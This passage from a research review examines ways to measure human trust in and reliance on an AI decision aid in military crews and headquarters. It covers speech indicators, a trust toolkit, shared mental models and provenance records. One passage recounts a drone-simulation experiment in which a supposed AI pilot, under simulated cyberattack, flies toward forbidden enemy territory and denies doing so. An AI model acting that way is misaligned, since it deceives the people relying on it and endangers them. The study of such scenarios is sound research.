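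The analysis of speech covered only four gunnery runs. Perception words such as "look", "heard" and "saw" generally made up 6–8% of the talk, compared with about 2.7% in ordinary language. In the run with the lowest gunnery score, they made up about 4%. Brewer and colleagues suggested that such words may indicate how well a crew is functioning, and perhaps how much it trusts its machines. The first suggestion is reasonable, since much of gunnery is telling other people what you can see. But with only four runs, there is a one-in-four chance that the lowest-scoring run would also have the fewest perception words by luck alone.

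The trials showed that researchers can collect all these data from a working crew. The research team concluded that the trials further validated combining several methods, but they didn't test whether word use and trust ratings were correlated, so the trials did not validate word counts as a measure of trust. The after-action reviews were more informative because the soldiers said directly that they had doubts about safety and reliability.

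### Three hundred variables and seven soldiers

The laboratory made a much more ambitious attempt using data from a vehicle simulator. In *Potential Indicators of Team Trust*, Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023) examined about 300 physiological and behavioural variables from a single crew of seven soldiers. The soldiers completed 17 scenarios of about an hour each over two weeks and repeatedly filled in questionnaires about their teammates and the automated systems.

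The analysis of speech looked for changes within each person. If a soldier trusted the team more than usual in one scenario, did that soldier also talk differently in it? This removes differences between habitually chatty and habitually quiet people. The main results were as follows:

| Speech measure | Trust measure | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotional tone | Teammates' trustworthiness | −0.20 | 0.039 |
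| Number of words | Trust in teammates overall | 0.20 | 0.041 |
| Words about companionship | Teammates' trustworthiness | 0.18 | 0.069 |
| Style matching, whole crew | Teammates' cooperation | 0.22 | 0.041 |
| Style matching, whole crew | Teammates' trustworthiness | 0.16 | 0.133 |
| Adjectives | Trust in automation | −0.22 | 0.023 |
| Style matching, whole crew | Trust in automation | −0.17 | 0.112 |

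Words of agreement and the balance between "I" and "we" were not significantly related to either kind of trust. Pupil sizes were more closely synchronised between two soldiers operating the same vehicle (average correlation 0.25) than between soldiers in different vehicles (0.14).

Chance is a strong alternative explanation for these results. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 300 variables against a single trust score would produce about 15 significant correlations even if none of the variables were related to trust. For speech alone, six kinds of content and two style-matching scores were each tested against five trust scores. That makes about 40 tests, of which two would be expected to be significant by chance. Crowell and colleagues found four. If the tests were independent, chance would produce four or more about one time in seven. A standard correction for 40 tests would require a p-value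 of about 0.001, and the smallest in the table is 0.023.

Even taken at face value, the relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.2 means the speech measure accounts for about 4% of the variation in soldiers' trust. The result for emotional tone was also the opposite of what was predicted. Crowell and colleagues suggest that soldiers who trusted their teammates felt free to complain, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the data. The report's summary lists companionship words as correlated with trust, though that result did not reach statistical significance.

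Transcription errors are another problem for the style-matching scores. Crowell and colleagues transcribed the speech with two programs, but had to use the less accurate one for style matching because the other didn't separate the radio channels. Speech recognition tends to garble short, unstressed words, which are the words that style matching counts.

Soldiers used fewer adjectives when they trusted the automation more, possibly because they expected the displays to pass on the details. This is perhaps the most interesting result for a headquarters because, if that explanation is right, people who trust a shared system have less to say to one another about what it shows. However, this is one correlation from one crew. The study also found no relationship between trust and how quickly crews responded to threats, unlike the Wingman data, which linked the two.

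### A toolkit ahead of its validation

During this work, the laboratory built software to collect such measures together. Neubauer, Baker and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary*. It was meant to track trust in or near real time, at first for researchers and eventually for commanders too. The first version had two modules.

The survey module offers ten trust questionnaires. Four measure a person's general tendency to trust people or technology, and six measure trust in a particular system. Researchers choose which to use and when to send them. The communication module has three tools:

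- A flow display shows how many messages each person sends and on which channel.
- A network tool calculates statistics such as betweenness, along with reciprocity (how often people answer those who address them) and centralisation (how far the links depend on a few people).
- A word counter sorts speech or text into categories, on the theory that a rise in, say, angry words may indicate a problem with trust.

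Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues (2023) write in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Software Development Documentation and User Guide* that the system should initially handle at least 14 people. They also planned to include physiological and behavioural measures.

The questionnaires have a research history, but the other measures had much less research behind them. Neubauer and colleagues wrote that communication flow, communication rates, physiological measures and facial analysis showed promise but "have yet to be fully validated". They also cited earlier work at the laboratory as evidence that researchers can infer trust from communication. The Wingman, Fort Carson and simulator studies support the caution about validation more than they support that claim.

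With the network tool, it is easy to mistake a measure of structure for a measure of trust. Neubauer and colleagues argue that people with high betweenness need to trust and be trusted for information to flow, so anyone trying to improve trust should start with them. This is sensible advice about where trust matters, but betweenness doesn't measure how much trust there is. In the valley exchange, the plans officer connects the other two because of the staff's structure, and would do so even if neither of them trusted the officer at all.

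The survey display has a similar problem because it marks high trust green and low trust red. A staff that fully trusted a bad aid would appear green throughout. Neubauer and colleagues recognised this and expected that a later version might have to use red for trust that was too high or too low. But the software would need the aid's error rate to do that, and the error rate can't be worked out from conversation.

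### Why people mirror each other's words

*Comparison of Lexical Alignment with a Teachable Robot* (2022) draws on earlier research that linked shared wording in conversation with rapport. Two people who settle on the same name for something have in effect agreed on how to think about it. That research also led to a prediction that shared wording would be a weaker sign of rapport when two students worked with a robot together than when one student worked with it alone, because more things affect how a group talks. This is a reason to interpret shared wording cautiously in a staff section, where most conversations involve several people.

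By contrast, the 2025 experiment *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* suggests that people mirror each other's words more when trust is lower. Its subtitle describes the extra mirroring as a response to uncertainty. The 42 participants played a resource-allocation game with a teammate trained to voice different levels of trust in an AI. If each participant met only one version of the teammate, there were about 14 people per version. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only a very large difference, of roughly one standard deviation or more.

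The two findings are compatible if people mirror words to make sure they understand each other. People who get on well do this almost without effort. When something is in doubt, people may do it deliberately, repeating a colleague's phrase to confirm that they heard it correctly or to clarify what it means. A plans officer who says "no enemy in the valley, you said?" is copying the intelligence officer's words because of doubt. Soldiers also mirror words because military procedure has them routinely repeat orders back, whether or not they trust each other.

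What communication shows about trust also depends on whether people are trusting their teammates or the automation. In the simulator, style matching went with higher ratings of teammates' cooperation (0.22) but, if anything, with lower trust in the automation (−0.17, not significant). This would fit with colleagues turning to one another when they doubt a machine. The comparison with the 2025 experiment is loose, because style matching counts function words, while that experiment concerned the reuse of each other's words more generally.

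The number of words is ambiguous in the same way. Crowell and colleagues expected soldiers to talk more to teammates they trusted, because they felt comfortable with them, but noted that soldiers might instead talk more to teammates they did not trust, because they felt a need to explain and instruct. If both happen, the effects may cancel out in the average, and a researcher would find no relationship between trust and word count even though trust affected every conversation.

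What people do while mirroring each other can help show what the mirroring means. If they also ask for sources and second checks, uncertainty is the likelier explanation. Comparing the same two people on different subjects also helps. If intelligence and plans staff mirror each other more when they discuss the aid's maps than when they discuss patrol reports, something about the maps is probably responsible. If they mirror each other equally on both, rapport or habit is more likely.

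### What a headquarters leaves in writing

Data is in some ways easier to collect in a headquarters than in a vehicle. Much of a headquarters' work runs through chat and email. Neubauer and colleagues point out that these provide the text, sender, recipient and time without transcription. A staff also has more varied conversations than a gunnery crew, which removes the main objection to style and flow measures in the Wingman study.

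A sender's name on a message no longer shows who wrote it. If two officers draft with the same chatbot, their function words will tend to match because the software generated them, so style matching would measure their use of the same tool. It is probably the measure least suited to a modern headquarters, except when applied to live speech.

It is also harder to tell who receives a message in chat than on a radio network. A message to a channel with 40 members nominally has 40 recipients, but perhaps only three read it. Running estimates have no conversational turns, since one officer changes a paragraph and another reads it the next morning. A flow diagram built from chat alone would leave out these estimates, which are one of the main routes by which an aid's output reaches a plan.

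Side conversations are a bigger problem, because the missing lines may be the important ones. Suppose the officers in the exchange about the valley had typed lines 1 to 3 and line 10 in chat, but said the other six at the intelligence officer's desk. The chat log would contain no request for a source and no mention of a patrol. A researcher would conclude that the plans officer accepted the aid's map without question, when that officer had asked two good questions and requested a check. Officers can now also ask the aid such questions, and these would appear only in the logs of aid use.

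Keyword searches also miss a lot. The toolkit's flow display was meant to pick out messages containing a chosen word, such as "agent". Searching the valley exchange for "aid" would find only line 3, because the officers then refer to the aid's output as "it", "that" and "the map", and by line 10 they use no searchable term for it.

Hand-coded communication acts transfer best from vehicles to headquarters, because asking for a source means much the same thing in both. They measure checking more directly than trust, but checking catches errors. Communication flow helps researchers find the people who pass estimates along, so that they can interview or survey them. Neither measure can replace a private rating of trust. Before using either as a sign of trust in a headquarters, researchers would have to show that it changes when private ratings do.

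### When nobody replies

If an intelligence officer posts the aid's estimate in a channel and nobody comments, the readers may be confident in it. They may also doubt it but not want to contradict a senior officer who has praised the aid, or they may have been too busy to open it. The log is the same in all three cases, so a researcher can't tell from it alone whether the readers trust the aid.

Overload does not always make a team go silent. Huang and colleagues describe research on surgical teams, which talked more overall during complex periods but alternated between long silences and bursts of speech. A researcher who sampled only ten minutes could catch just a silence or just a burst, and so misjudge how much the team talked.

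Comparing messages within the log can help explain why a team has gone quiet. Overloaded people should say less about every subject, whereas people who are confident in the aid should only ask fewer questions about its output. Deference should be strongest in channels that the commander reads, so comparing these with channels that only junior staff use would help. This comparison is imperfect because people may also save trivial questions for the junior channels.

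When a team sends few messages, it is easy to mistake overload for trust. If the plans section sends 40 messages in a normal hour and four question an estimate, its rate is 10%. In a busy hour it sends ten messages, and none questions an estimate. If the officers were as sceptical as before, this would still happen 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), so the lack of questions is weak evidence of greater trust.

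A more direct method is to question some of the people who stayed silent. Soon after an estimate appears, a researcher could privately ask a few of them, chosen at random, whether they had read it, whether they had any doubts, and if so, why they had not raised them. This interrupts people's work, which communication measures were meant to avoid, but asking a few people three questions is far less disruptive than giving the whole staff a full questionnaire.

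## Whether staff share the same understanding of the aid

A planner who says nothing about the aid's estimate may believe that another section has already checked it. If that section believes the planners do the checking, nobody checks the estimate. Both sections might report moderate trust in the aid and exchange normal messages about it, so neither a trust questionnaire nor a chat log would reveal the gap. A researcher has to ask both sections what they think the aid can do and who does what with its output.

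In psychology, a mental model is a person's organised knowledge of how something works, which they use to explain what they see and predict what will happen next. A team has a shared mental model to the extent that its members' models overlap. Cannon-Bowers and Salas applied the idea to teams in 1990, after noticing that expert teams could often coordinate without talking (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*). Staff who rarely talk may therefore understand each other well, or only think they do.

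In 1993 Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that an effective team shares four models, which Lim and Klein (2006) describe in *Team mental models and team performance*. For the aid that maps enemy positions, they might include these beliefs:

- Equipment: the aid works from last night's drone pictures and can't find vehicles under trees.
- Task: a missed enemy unit matters most on the route of the main force.
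- Interaction: the intelligence section checks each map before it enters the estimate.
- Teammates: the intelligence officer is good at spotting bad maps but is new to this terrain.

Researchers often merge the first two into "taskwork" and the last two into "teamwork".

### Agreeing and being right

Suppose all three officers believe that the aid can find vehicles under trees, but it can't. Their mental models of the aid are identical on this point, and all are wrong. If the valley is wooded, they will plan the advance without any of them questioning whether the aid can find vehicles there.

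Similarity is how closely members' models match one another. Accuracy is how closely they match the truth, or an expert's model that stands in for it. Members whose models are highly accurate must also have similar models, but members can have similar models that are all wrong. If two officers each judge ten true-or-false statements about the aid and each get nine right, they must agree on at least eight. If each gets five right, they could agree on all ten or on none.

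### Who knows what, and what is happening now

It would be wasteful for everyone in a headquarters to learn everything about the aid. A commander who doesn't know about the aid's problem with trees may do fine by knowing which analyst to ask. This is called transactive memory, in which members of a group hold different knowledge and know who holds what. A researcher could measure it by asking each officer who would know whether a map of wooded ground is reliable, then checking whether the officers name the same person and whether that person knows.

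An aid can disturb a team's transactive memory, which is its members' shared understanding of who knows what. In a dissertation on AI teammates, Larson (2021) asks how people adjust this memory when an AI joins the team. In a headquarters, officers might start to rely on the aid for enemy positions. The analyst who used to plot those positions by hand might then stop keeping up with them, while colleagues would still name that analyst as the person to ask.

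Team situation awareness is the team's understanding of what is happening at the moment, while a mental model lasts from one day to the next. For example, a team's mental model may include the fact that the aid misses vehicles under trees. The team has situation awareness when it recognises that this morning's map covers a wooded valley and so might be missing some vehicles. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, propose that teams turn mental models into situation awareness. But three officers who all know about the problem with trees will still miss the danger if none of them notices that the valley is wooded.

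Researchers don't use these terms consistently. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus list more than 50 names for some form of team cognition, so it is safer to look at what participants were asked to do than at what researchers call the result.

### Getting a mental model onto paper

The usual methods give people a list of concepts and ask how they fit together.

- Relatedness ratings: the person rates every pair of concepts, for example from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related).
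- Card sorting: the person puts cards with the concepts on them into piles, and concepts in the same pile count as related.
- Concept maps: the person arranges concepts or actions in a diagram, often in the order in which they should happen.

Rating every pair of concepts takes a long time. Five concepts need 10 ratings, and 14 need 91. The researcher also chooses the concepts, and one that is missing from the list can't appear in anyone's model. If the list for a decision aid left out "human check", the researcher could not discover that two sections disagree about it. Asking people to describe the process in their own words avoids this problem, but someone then has to code the descriptions.

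An ordinary questionnaire is quicker, but an item such as "I understand what the aid can do" measures how much people think they know, not how they think the parts of the aid fit together.

### Two officers and a missing check

Many studies turn relatedness ratings into a network with a program called Pathfinder, which keeps a link between two concepts only if no indirect path between them is shorter. In an example adapted from Lim and Klein, a hypothetical intelligence officer's ratings are converted into distances from 1 (closely related) to 7 (unrelated). The distance is 1 between the aid and the estimate, 3 between the estimate and the human check, and 5 between the aid and the check. The path from the aid to the check through the estimate has a length of 1 + 3 = 4, which is less than 5, so Pathfinder drops the direct link.

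Suppose the intelligence and plans officers each rate every pair of five concepts: aid, sensor report, estimate, human check and decision. Pathfinder reduces each officer's ratings to four links.

- Intelligence officer: aid–report, aid–estimate, estimate–check, check–decision.
- Plans officer: aid–report, aid–check, check–estimate, estimate–decision.

One measure of how well the networks match is closeness, $C$. For each concept, take its neighbours, meaning the concepts linked directly to it. Divide the number of neighbours that the two networks share by the number that appear in either, then average over the concepts:

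$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{shared neighbours of concept } i}{\text{all neighbours of concept } i}$$

| Concept | Neighbours, intelligence officer | Neighbours, plans officer | Shared / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | report, estimate | report, check | 1/3 |
| Sensor report | aid | aid | 1/1 |
| Estimate | aid, check | check, decision | 1/3 |
| Human check | estimate, decision | aid, estimate | 1/3 |
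| Decision | check | estimate | 0/2 |

The ratios add up to 2, and 2/5 gives a closeness of 0.4.

Where each officer places the check matters more than the score. The intelligence officer believes the plans section does it, between the estimate and the decision, while the plans officer believes the intelligence section does it, between the aid and the estimate. Both would sincerely say that a person checks the aid's output before the commander decides, but if neither section does, all of the aid's errors in the earlier calculation would reach the approved plan.

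Closeness can miss this problem because Pathfinder's links show that two concepts belong together, not who does what. If both officers had drawn the plans officer's network, $C$ would be 1, yet the intelligence officer might still assume that someone from plans checks the map before it enters the estimate. The researcher should also ask which section does the check and record that section's name. If the form offered only "my section" and "the other section", both officers would tick the second box and appear to agree.

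A score of 0.4 also means little by itself, because these officers could easily share two links by chance. Five concepts have ten possible links, and two people who each picked four at random would share at least two about 55% of the time. Other indices also give different scores for the same networks. Lim and Klein divided the number of shared links by the number of distinct links, which here gives 2/6, or 0.33.

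To measure accuracy, the researcher compares each officer's network with a reference, and the result depends on the reference. If the reference is the headquarters' written procedure and it matches the plans officer's network, that officer scores 1 and the intelligence officer scores 0.4. In practice, though, the aid feeds the estimate, the estimate feeds the decision, and the check is linked to nothing. Against that network, the plans officer scores 0.53 and the intelligence officer 0.47, so an officer who knows the procedure perfectly can still be badly wrong about what the staff does.

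### Evidence from human teams

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat flight simulation. Each student separately rated how task concepts were related to one another, and did the same for team concepts. Pairs with more similar mental models of the task or the team later worked together better and performed better. Teamwork, such as coordination and communication, accounted for the entire link with performance. According to Lim and Klein, a similar experiment in 2005 found these benefits for taskwork models but not for teamwork models.

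Lim and Klein studied teams closer to a military staff than student pairs are: 71 combat teams in the Singapore Army, each with seven or eight soldiers and a sergeant in charge. Ten weeks after the teams formed, the soldiers rated all 91 pairs among 14 statements about equipment and tasks, and another 91 pairs of statements about how the team worked together. Three experienced captains rated the same pairs, and their ratings were the standard for accuracy. Three weeks later, assessors scored the teams on six tasks in the jungle, including laying an ambush and securing a road junction.

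Similarity averaged only 0.20, so two soldiers who had trained together for ten weeks shared about a fifth of their links. Teams with more similar taskwork models performed better (a correlation of 0.29), and the accuracy of those models was more strongly correlated with performance (0.42). After allowing for differences between battalions, similarity and accuracy together explained another 19% of the variation in performance for taskwork models and 10% for teamwork models.

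The study is less informative about whether similarity or accuracy matters more. Teams whose members had similar models also tended to have accurate ones (the correlation was 0.57 for taskwork), so the two effects are hard to separate. Lim and Klein reported separate effects for both, but they used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance. On the usual two-tailed test, taskwork accuracy would not have been significant (p of about 0.10). Lim and Klein also expected similarity to help most in teams with accurate models. They found no sign of this, but the standard error was more than twice the estimate of this effect, so the study could easily have missed a real one.

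Training headquarters staff to hold the same view of an aid helps only if that view is right. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 65 studies of 3,738 teams and found that the similarity of members' understanding and its accuracy predicted team performance about equally well, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.34. These correlations are averages across many topics. For a fact such as whether the aid can detect objects through trees, there is little reason to expect agreement on the wrong answer to help.

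Transactive memory correlated more strongly with performance (0.44) than similarity and accuracy combined (0.32). Some of the studies measured it by asking members how well they knew one another's expertise, and people on a successful team may give flattering answers. But the gap was no smaller when researchers measured performance objectively (0.42 against 0.26), so flattery is probably not the whole explanation. This is good news for a large headquarters, because teaching 200 people whom to ask about the aid is much easier than teaching them all how it works.

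DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also found that similar and accurate mental models correlated more strongly with performance in teams that mainly make decisions (0.40) than in teams that carry out physical tasks together, such as combat crews (0.25). They had expected the opposite. A planning staff is closer to the decision-making teams, although the review's examples of such teams are management teams that set budgets and plan jointly.

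### Whether the choice of measure matters

In a smaller meta-analysis the same year, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 23 studies to find out which measures work best. They looked at how well similarity predicted performance and teamwork behaviour such as coordinating and planning.

| How researchers elicited the models | Correlation with teamwork | Correlation with performance |
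|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | 0.27 (6 studies) | 0.23 (9 studies) |
| Concept maps or card sorting | 0.17 (3 studies) | 0.31 (6 studies) |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 (5 studies) | 0.39 (6 studies) |
| Open descriptions | one study only | 0.56 (2 studies) |

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus concluded that any kind of measure predicts performance, but only measures that capture how knowledge is organised predict teamwork. The claim about performance is well supported. The claim about teamwork rests largely on the average correlation of −0.05 for questionnaires, and they estimated that the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.4, depending on the study. In their larger review, measures that ignored structure did predict teamwork (0.21), though less well than those that captured it (0.32). They also warned against fine comparisons between methods based on so few studies.

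They also pointed out that card sorts and long lists of pairs are least feasible in the settings where shared models are thought to matter most, including military ones. Lim and Klein collected such data from 548 people, but in a training programme. Officers in a headquarters on operations won't each complete 182 ratings for a researcher. Since questionnaires predicted performance at least as well, a short one about the aid is a reasonable choice there, preferably with questions that have right answers. The few pairs that concern the check can be added with little extra work.

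### Teams that include an AI

There is much less evidence on teams with AI. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, found it unclear how shared models form in such teams and how to quantify them.

Part of the difficulty is deciding whose understanding to compare. A researcher can ask a language model to rate the same 91 pairs, but its ratings are generated text and may not reflect how it produces a map. For a decision aid, it makes more sense to compare what officers believe about it with its record in tests.

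Schelble and colleagues measured the similarity of team members' mental models in *I See You*, an experiment with a simulated emergency response. They compared human-only teams with teams that included AI agents, and varied how much spatial awareness the teams had. Teams with agents performed better, and those with several agents performed best. When spatial awareness was high, mental models tended to be more similar in teams with agents and less similar in human-only teams. The difference between the patterns was significant, but the tests within each kind of team were inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't establish that more spatial information helps either kind to agree. In written answers, participants indicated that the spatial information helped them form more accurate mental models and understand the agent. This is encouraging for designers of an aid's display, though people can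 feel that they understand software better when they don't.

Other researchers have begun to vary the mental models themselves. *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, a Georgia Tech dissertation, varies how correct the task models are and how complete the team models are. That distinction would be useful in a headquarters. An officer who has never heard that the aid misses vehicles under trees has an incomplete model, which a briefing would fix. An officer who is sure that the aid finds them has an incorrect model, and may need to see the aid miss some.

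Narayanan and Feigh's 2025 study, *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making*, looks at hierarchical teams, which are structured more like a headquarters. They expect people to stay at the top in safety-critical decisions, supported by teams of people and AI or of AI alone. If they are right, the commander has to understand the team below as well as the aid. In the valley example, the commander would need to know that no one on the staff has checked the map.

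### Is a team's thinking in its members' heads?

*Team Cognition as Interaction* summarises Cooke and colleagues' 2013 theory of interactive team cognition. In this theory, a team's cognition is an activity that takes place in the interactions between members, and researchers have to measure it at the level of the team. Cooke and colleagues therefore rejected the assumption, made in everything so far, that a researcher can learn how a team thinks by examining its members one at a time.

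Suppose the intelligence officer knows that the aid misses vehicles under trees, and the plans officer knows that the valley is wooded. Together they know enough to doubt the map, but catching the error depends on one of them saying something. Their networks would be the same whether or not either spoke up. Overlapping knowledge may not even be necessary. The National Academies committee mentions teams of people and animals, which work together without sharing mental models.

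An experiment on simulated drone flights shows what a researcher who took this view would measure. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) formed 22 teams, each with two people and a supposed AI pilot played by an experimenter. They introduced faults over ten missions and used the number each team overcame as a measure of situation awareness. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory while denying it. Because the experimenters had pointed out this forbidden area to the navigator in training, the team could respond without a shared model of the map, as long as one person who knew the area noticed and raised the alarm.

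A defender of shared mental models can reply that people's beliefs partly cause how they interact. The intelligence officer never mentions trees because they think the plans staff will check the map anyway. A researcher who recorded only the interaction would see that nobody raised the problem but would not know why. Knowing what people believe also lets a researcher predict problems before they occur, whereas a test with faults covers only the faults the researcher thought of. Overlap between separately measured mental models also predicts how teams perform, which would be odd if the overlap were irrelevant.

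The result from Mathieu and colleagues fits both accounts. Teams whose members had similar mental models tended to perform better, but only through better teamwork. This suggests that observing how members interact helps predict how well a team will do, and that improving the interaction starts with finding out what they believe.

In a headquarters, researchers who take the first view would ask both officers who checks the aid's maps. Those who take the second would put a wrong map into an exercise and record whether anyone catches it, how long that takes and who tells whom. Communication measures would help them trace the exchange. The planted error gives better evidence of whether the staff catches mistakes, but the question takes only a minute and doesn't need an exercise, so there is little reason to leave it out.

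### What shared understanding reveals about trust

None of these methods measures trust. Two officers can have the same accurate understanding of the aid, but one may be less willing to depend on it and so give a lower rating in a trust survey, perhaps because that officer's own soldiers will be at risk. Two others may both rate their trust at 4 out of 5, even though one believes the aid uses live video and the other knows it uses last night's pictures.

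Measuring how staff understand the aid also helps to judge what their trust is based on. McNeese and colleagues gave their participants a trust questionnaire after the fourth mission and again after the tenth. Trust in the supposed AI pilot fell over time, even in the best-performing teams. The second questionnaire came just after the pilot had flown towards the enemy and denied it, so the participants may have learned something true about the pilot. A few questions at each point about what the pilot could and couldn't do would have helped to show whether they had.

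Staff who understand the aid's limits may still make poor decisions. The National Academies committee cites conflicting results on whether matching people's trust to a machine's abilities improves joint performance. It also cites an argument that such matching makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases. For example, knowing that the aid misses vehicles under trees is of little use to an officer whose only other evidence is the same drone pictures. To benefit, the officer needs a patrol to send, or at least another route to choose.

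A researcher could ask headquarters staff the usual trust question and ten true-or-false questions about the aid, using the aid's test results as the answer key. High trust with mostly right answers needs no action. High trust with wrong answers is the most worrying combination, while low trust with wrong answers may mean that the staff are ignoring something useful.

The reference answers need to be dated. In the Singapore study, three captains could supply the reference because infantry tactics change slowly, but a software update can make a correct belief about an aid false overnight. The officers who learned the aid's limits most thoroughly may be the last to check whether those limits still apply.

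## Tracing who relied on which output

A quiz can show that a plans officer misunderstands the aid, and a planted error can show that a staff lets mistakes through, but neither shows whose work a particular output shaped. If the main force meets an enemy in the valley, a researcher will want to trace the aid's map from the intelligence officer's screen to the signed order and find out what each officer would have done with a different map.

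### From the screen to the product

Following an output through a staff means measuring four things that are easy to confuse:

- Exposure: the output was on someone's screen.
- Adoption: all or part of the output entered a product, such as an estimate.
- Reliance: the person's work would have differed had the output differed.
- Indirect reliance: the same, except that the output reached the person through a colleague's product, whether or not they knew where it came from.

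An officer can adopt an output without relying on it. For example, an officer might paste in the aid's paragraph on the weather to save typing, because it matches what they were about to write, but would have thrown it out if it had disagreed. An officer can also rely on an output without adopting it, which is harder to spot. After seeing the aid's map, an officer might decide to delete yesterday's warning about the valley. The map has then changed the new estimate, even though nothing from the map appears in it.

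Researchers have several ways to investigate, and each can establish different things.

| | Log of the aid's use | Document history | Interview | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Yes, but not whether anyone read the output | Only for outputs that someone pasted | What the officer remembers seeing | Yes, because the researcher controls it |
| Adoption | Only if the log includes copying | Yes for pasted text, often not for retyped text | Can fill gaps left by retyping | Yes, by comparing products |
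| Reliance | No | No | The officer's guess | Yes, as an average over many cases |
| Indirect reliance | No | The route, but not the effect | Whether the officer knew the origin | Yes, if the researcher follows a changed output into later products |

Reliance is hard to measure because it depends on what an officer would have done with a different output, which nobody observes. An experiment can estimate it by comparing similar cases in which the outputs differ. Suppose an aid returns 100 lists of enemy positions during an exercise, and in a random half of them the researcher moves one enemy company to the wrong side of a river. Of the 50 altered lists, 35 lead to estimates with the company on the wrong side. Of the 50 unaltered lists, 5 lead to the same error because of mistakes elsewhere. The reliance rate is 70% − 10% = 60%, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

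This rate describes the staff as a whole and doesn't identify which officers relied on the aid. About 5 of the 35 wrong estimates would probably have been wrong anyway, so the chance that the altered list caused any particular wrong estimate is about 30 in 35, or 86%. That figure holds only if the altered list never led a suspicious officer to correct a position they would otherwise have got wrong.

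Researchers can also vary the source of the advice while keeping its content nearly the same. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which people were less likely to adjust almost identical recommendations when they came from an algorithm. A log of their edits could not have shown that the source mattered. The adjustments people made reduced the accuracy of the final estimates, so researchers shouldn't treat every edit to an aid's output as a sign of good checking.

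### A provenance record for the valley plan

A provenance record lists what went into a product, who made it, with which tool and when. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has a general standard for such records called PROV. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) sets out its data model, which has three core types: entities, activities and agents. Dublin Core, an organisation for metadata standards, summarises an entity as a physical, digital or conceptual thing with fixed aspects, and an activity as something that happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity or entity.

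In the valley example, the aid's map comes with a list of the positions it plots. A record of the path from that list to the order could look like this:

1. At 06:10 the intelligence officer queries the aid. The query is an activity that uses one entity, last night's drone pictures, and generates another, a list of nine enemy positions. Its agents are the officer and the aid, with its version number.
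2. At 06:30 the officer edits the list into the estimate, deleting one position because a patrol found it abandoned. This activity uses the list and the patrol's report, and generates version 3 of the estimate, with eight positions.
3. At 08:00 the plans officer uses version 3 and a terrain map to develop a course of action. It sends the main force through the valley, where the estimate shows no enemy.
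4. At 10:00 the commander approves the course of action, which generates the signed order.

PROV has a named relation for each link. The second step would be:

```
used(editing, aid_list)
used(editing, patrol_report)
wasGeneratedBy(estimate_v3, editing)
wasAssociatedWith(editing, intelligence_officer)
wasDerivedFrom(estimate_v3, aid_list)
wasAttributedTo(estimate_v3, intelligence_officer)
```

The relations are general enough that IVOA (2019), an astronomers' alliance that sets data standards, included all of these in its own provenance model.

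Anyone can now follow the links from the order back to the drone pictures. This is useful before anything goes wrong. If the intelligence and logistics estimates both lead back to the same output, a planner can see that their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

An entity has fixed aspects, so every edit to the estimate creates a new entity. Suppose the intelligence officer corrects a position at 09:00, creating version 4. The plan still derives from version 3, but someone who looked only at the latest estimate would think the planner had the corrected position.

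Records that link only whole documents exaggerate an aid's influence. If the order derives from the estimate and the estimate derives from the list, everything in the order appears to derive from the list, including the paragraph on drinking water. Linking individual paragraphs avoids this, but officers won't do it by hand under time pressure, so the software would have to. Even perfect links would show only how the list could have affected the order, so the experiment with altered lists is still necessary to measure how often it does.

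### Spoken and retyped findings

If the plans officer tells the commander "Yes, the valley is clear" in a corridor, there is no document to link. PROV's wasInformedBy relation can connect the two activities without describing what passed between them, but someone still has to enter that connection.

Retyping is a less obvious way to lose track of who relied on an output. If the estimate and the planning tool are on separate networks, the plans officer may read the positions on one screen and type them into the tool. The tool then records the plans officer as their author, with no sign that they came from the aid.

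If the record captures each handover 80% of the time, it captures all three handovers between the list and the order in only 51% of cases (0.8³). People in a hurry tend to speak instead of writing, so the record is probably least complete when officers are also most likely to skip a check.

Some findings can be traced to the aid even after someone has retyped them. A ten-digit military grid reference specifies a location to the nearest metre, so if the same ten digits appear in the aid's list and in the order, they almost certainly have a common origin. A researcher would still have to rule out an earlier report that both the aid and the order's writer had used. A phrase like "The valley is clear" is too common to trace by its wording, and only an interview soon afterwards is likely to reveal where it came from.

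### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose the intelligence officer puts the aid's list into the estimate while the operations officer loads the same list onto the headquarters' shared map. The plans officer sees both, and either alone would have made the valley look safe. A researcher who removed one officer's use at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered, because the plan would stay the same each time. If the researcher instead changed the list to show an enemy in the valley, the enemy would appear in both products and the plan would change. This would show that the plan relied on the list, but not how much of that reliance to attribute to each officer.

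Reliance is also hard to trace when an officer would have written the same estimate without the aid. Suppose the aid's list and the patrol reports both show an empty valley, and the officer would have reached that conclusion from the patrol reports alone. Removing the list would not change the estimate. Replacing it with a list that puts tanks in the valley might change the estimate, if the officer would have believed the aid over the patrols. By the definition used here, that officer relied on the aid.

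Removal shows what the aid added, so it is the better comparison for deciding whether an aid is worth having, while replacement is better for finding out whether the aid's errors would go unnoticed. A claim about reliance is incomplete unless it states what the replacement output was, because an officer who would reject a list that put tanks in a lake might accept one that moved a company by a kilometre.

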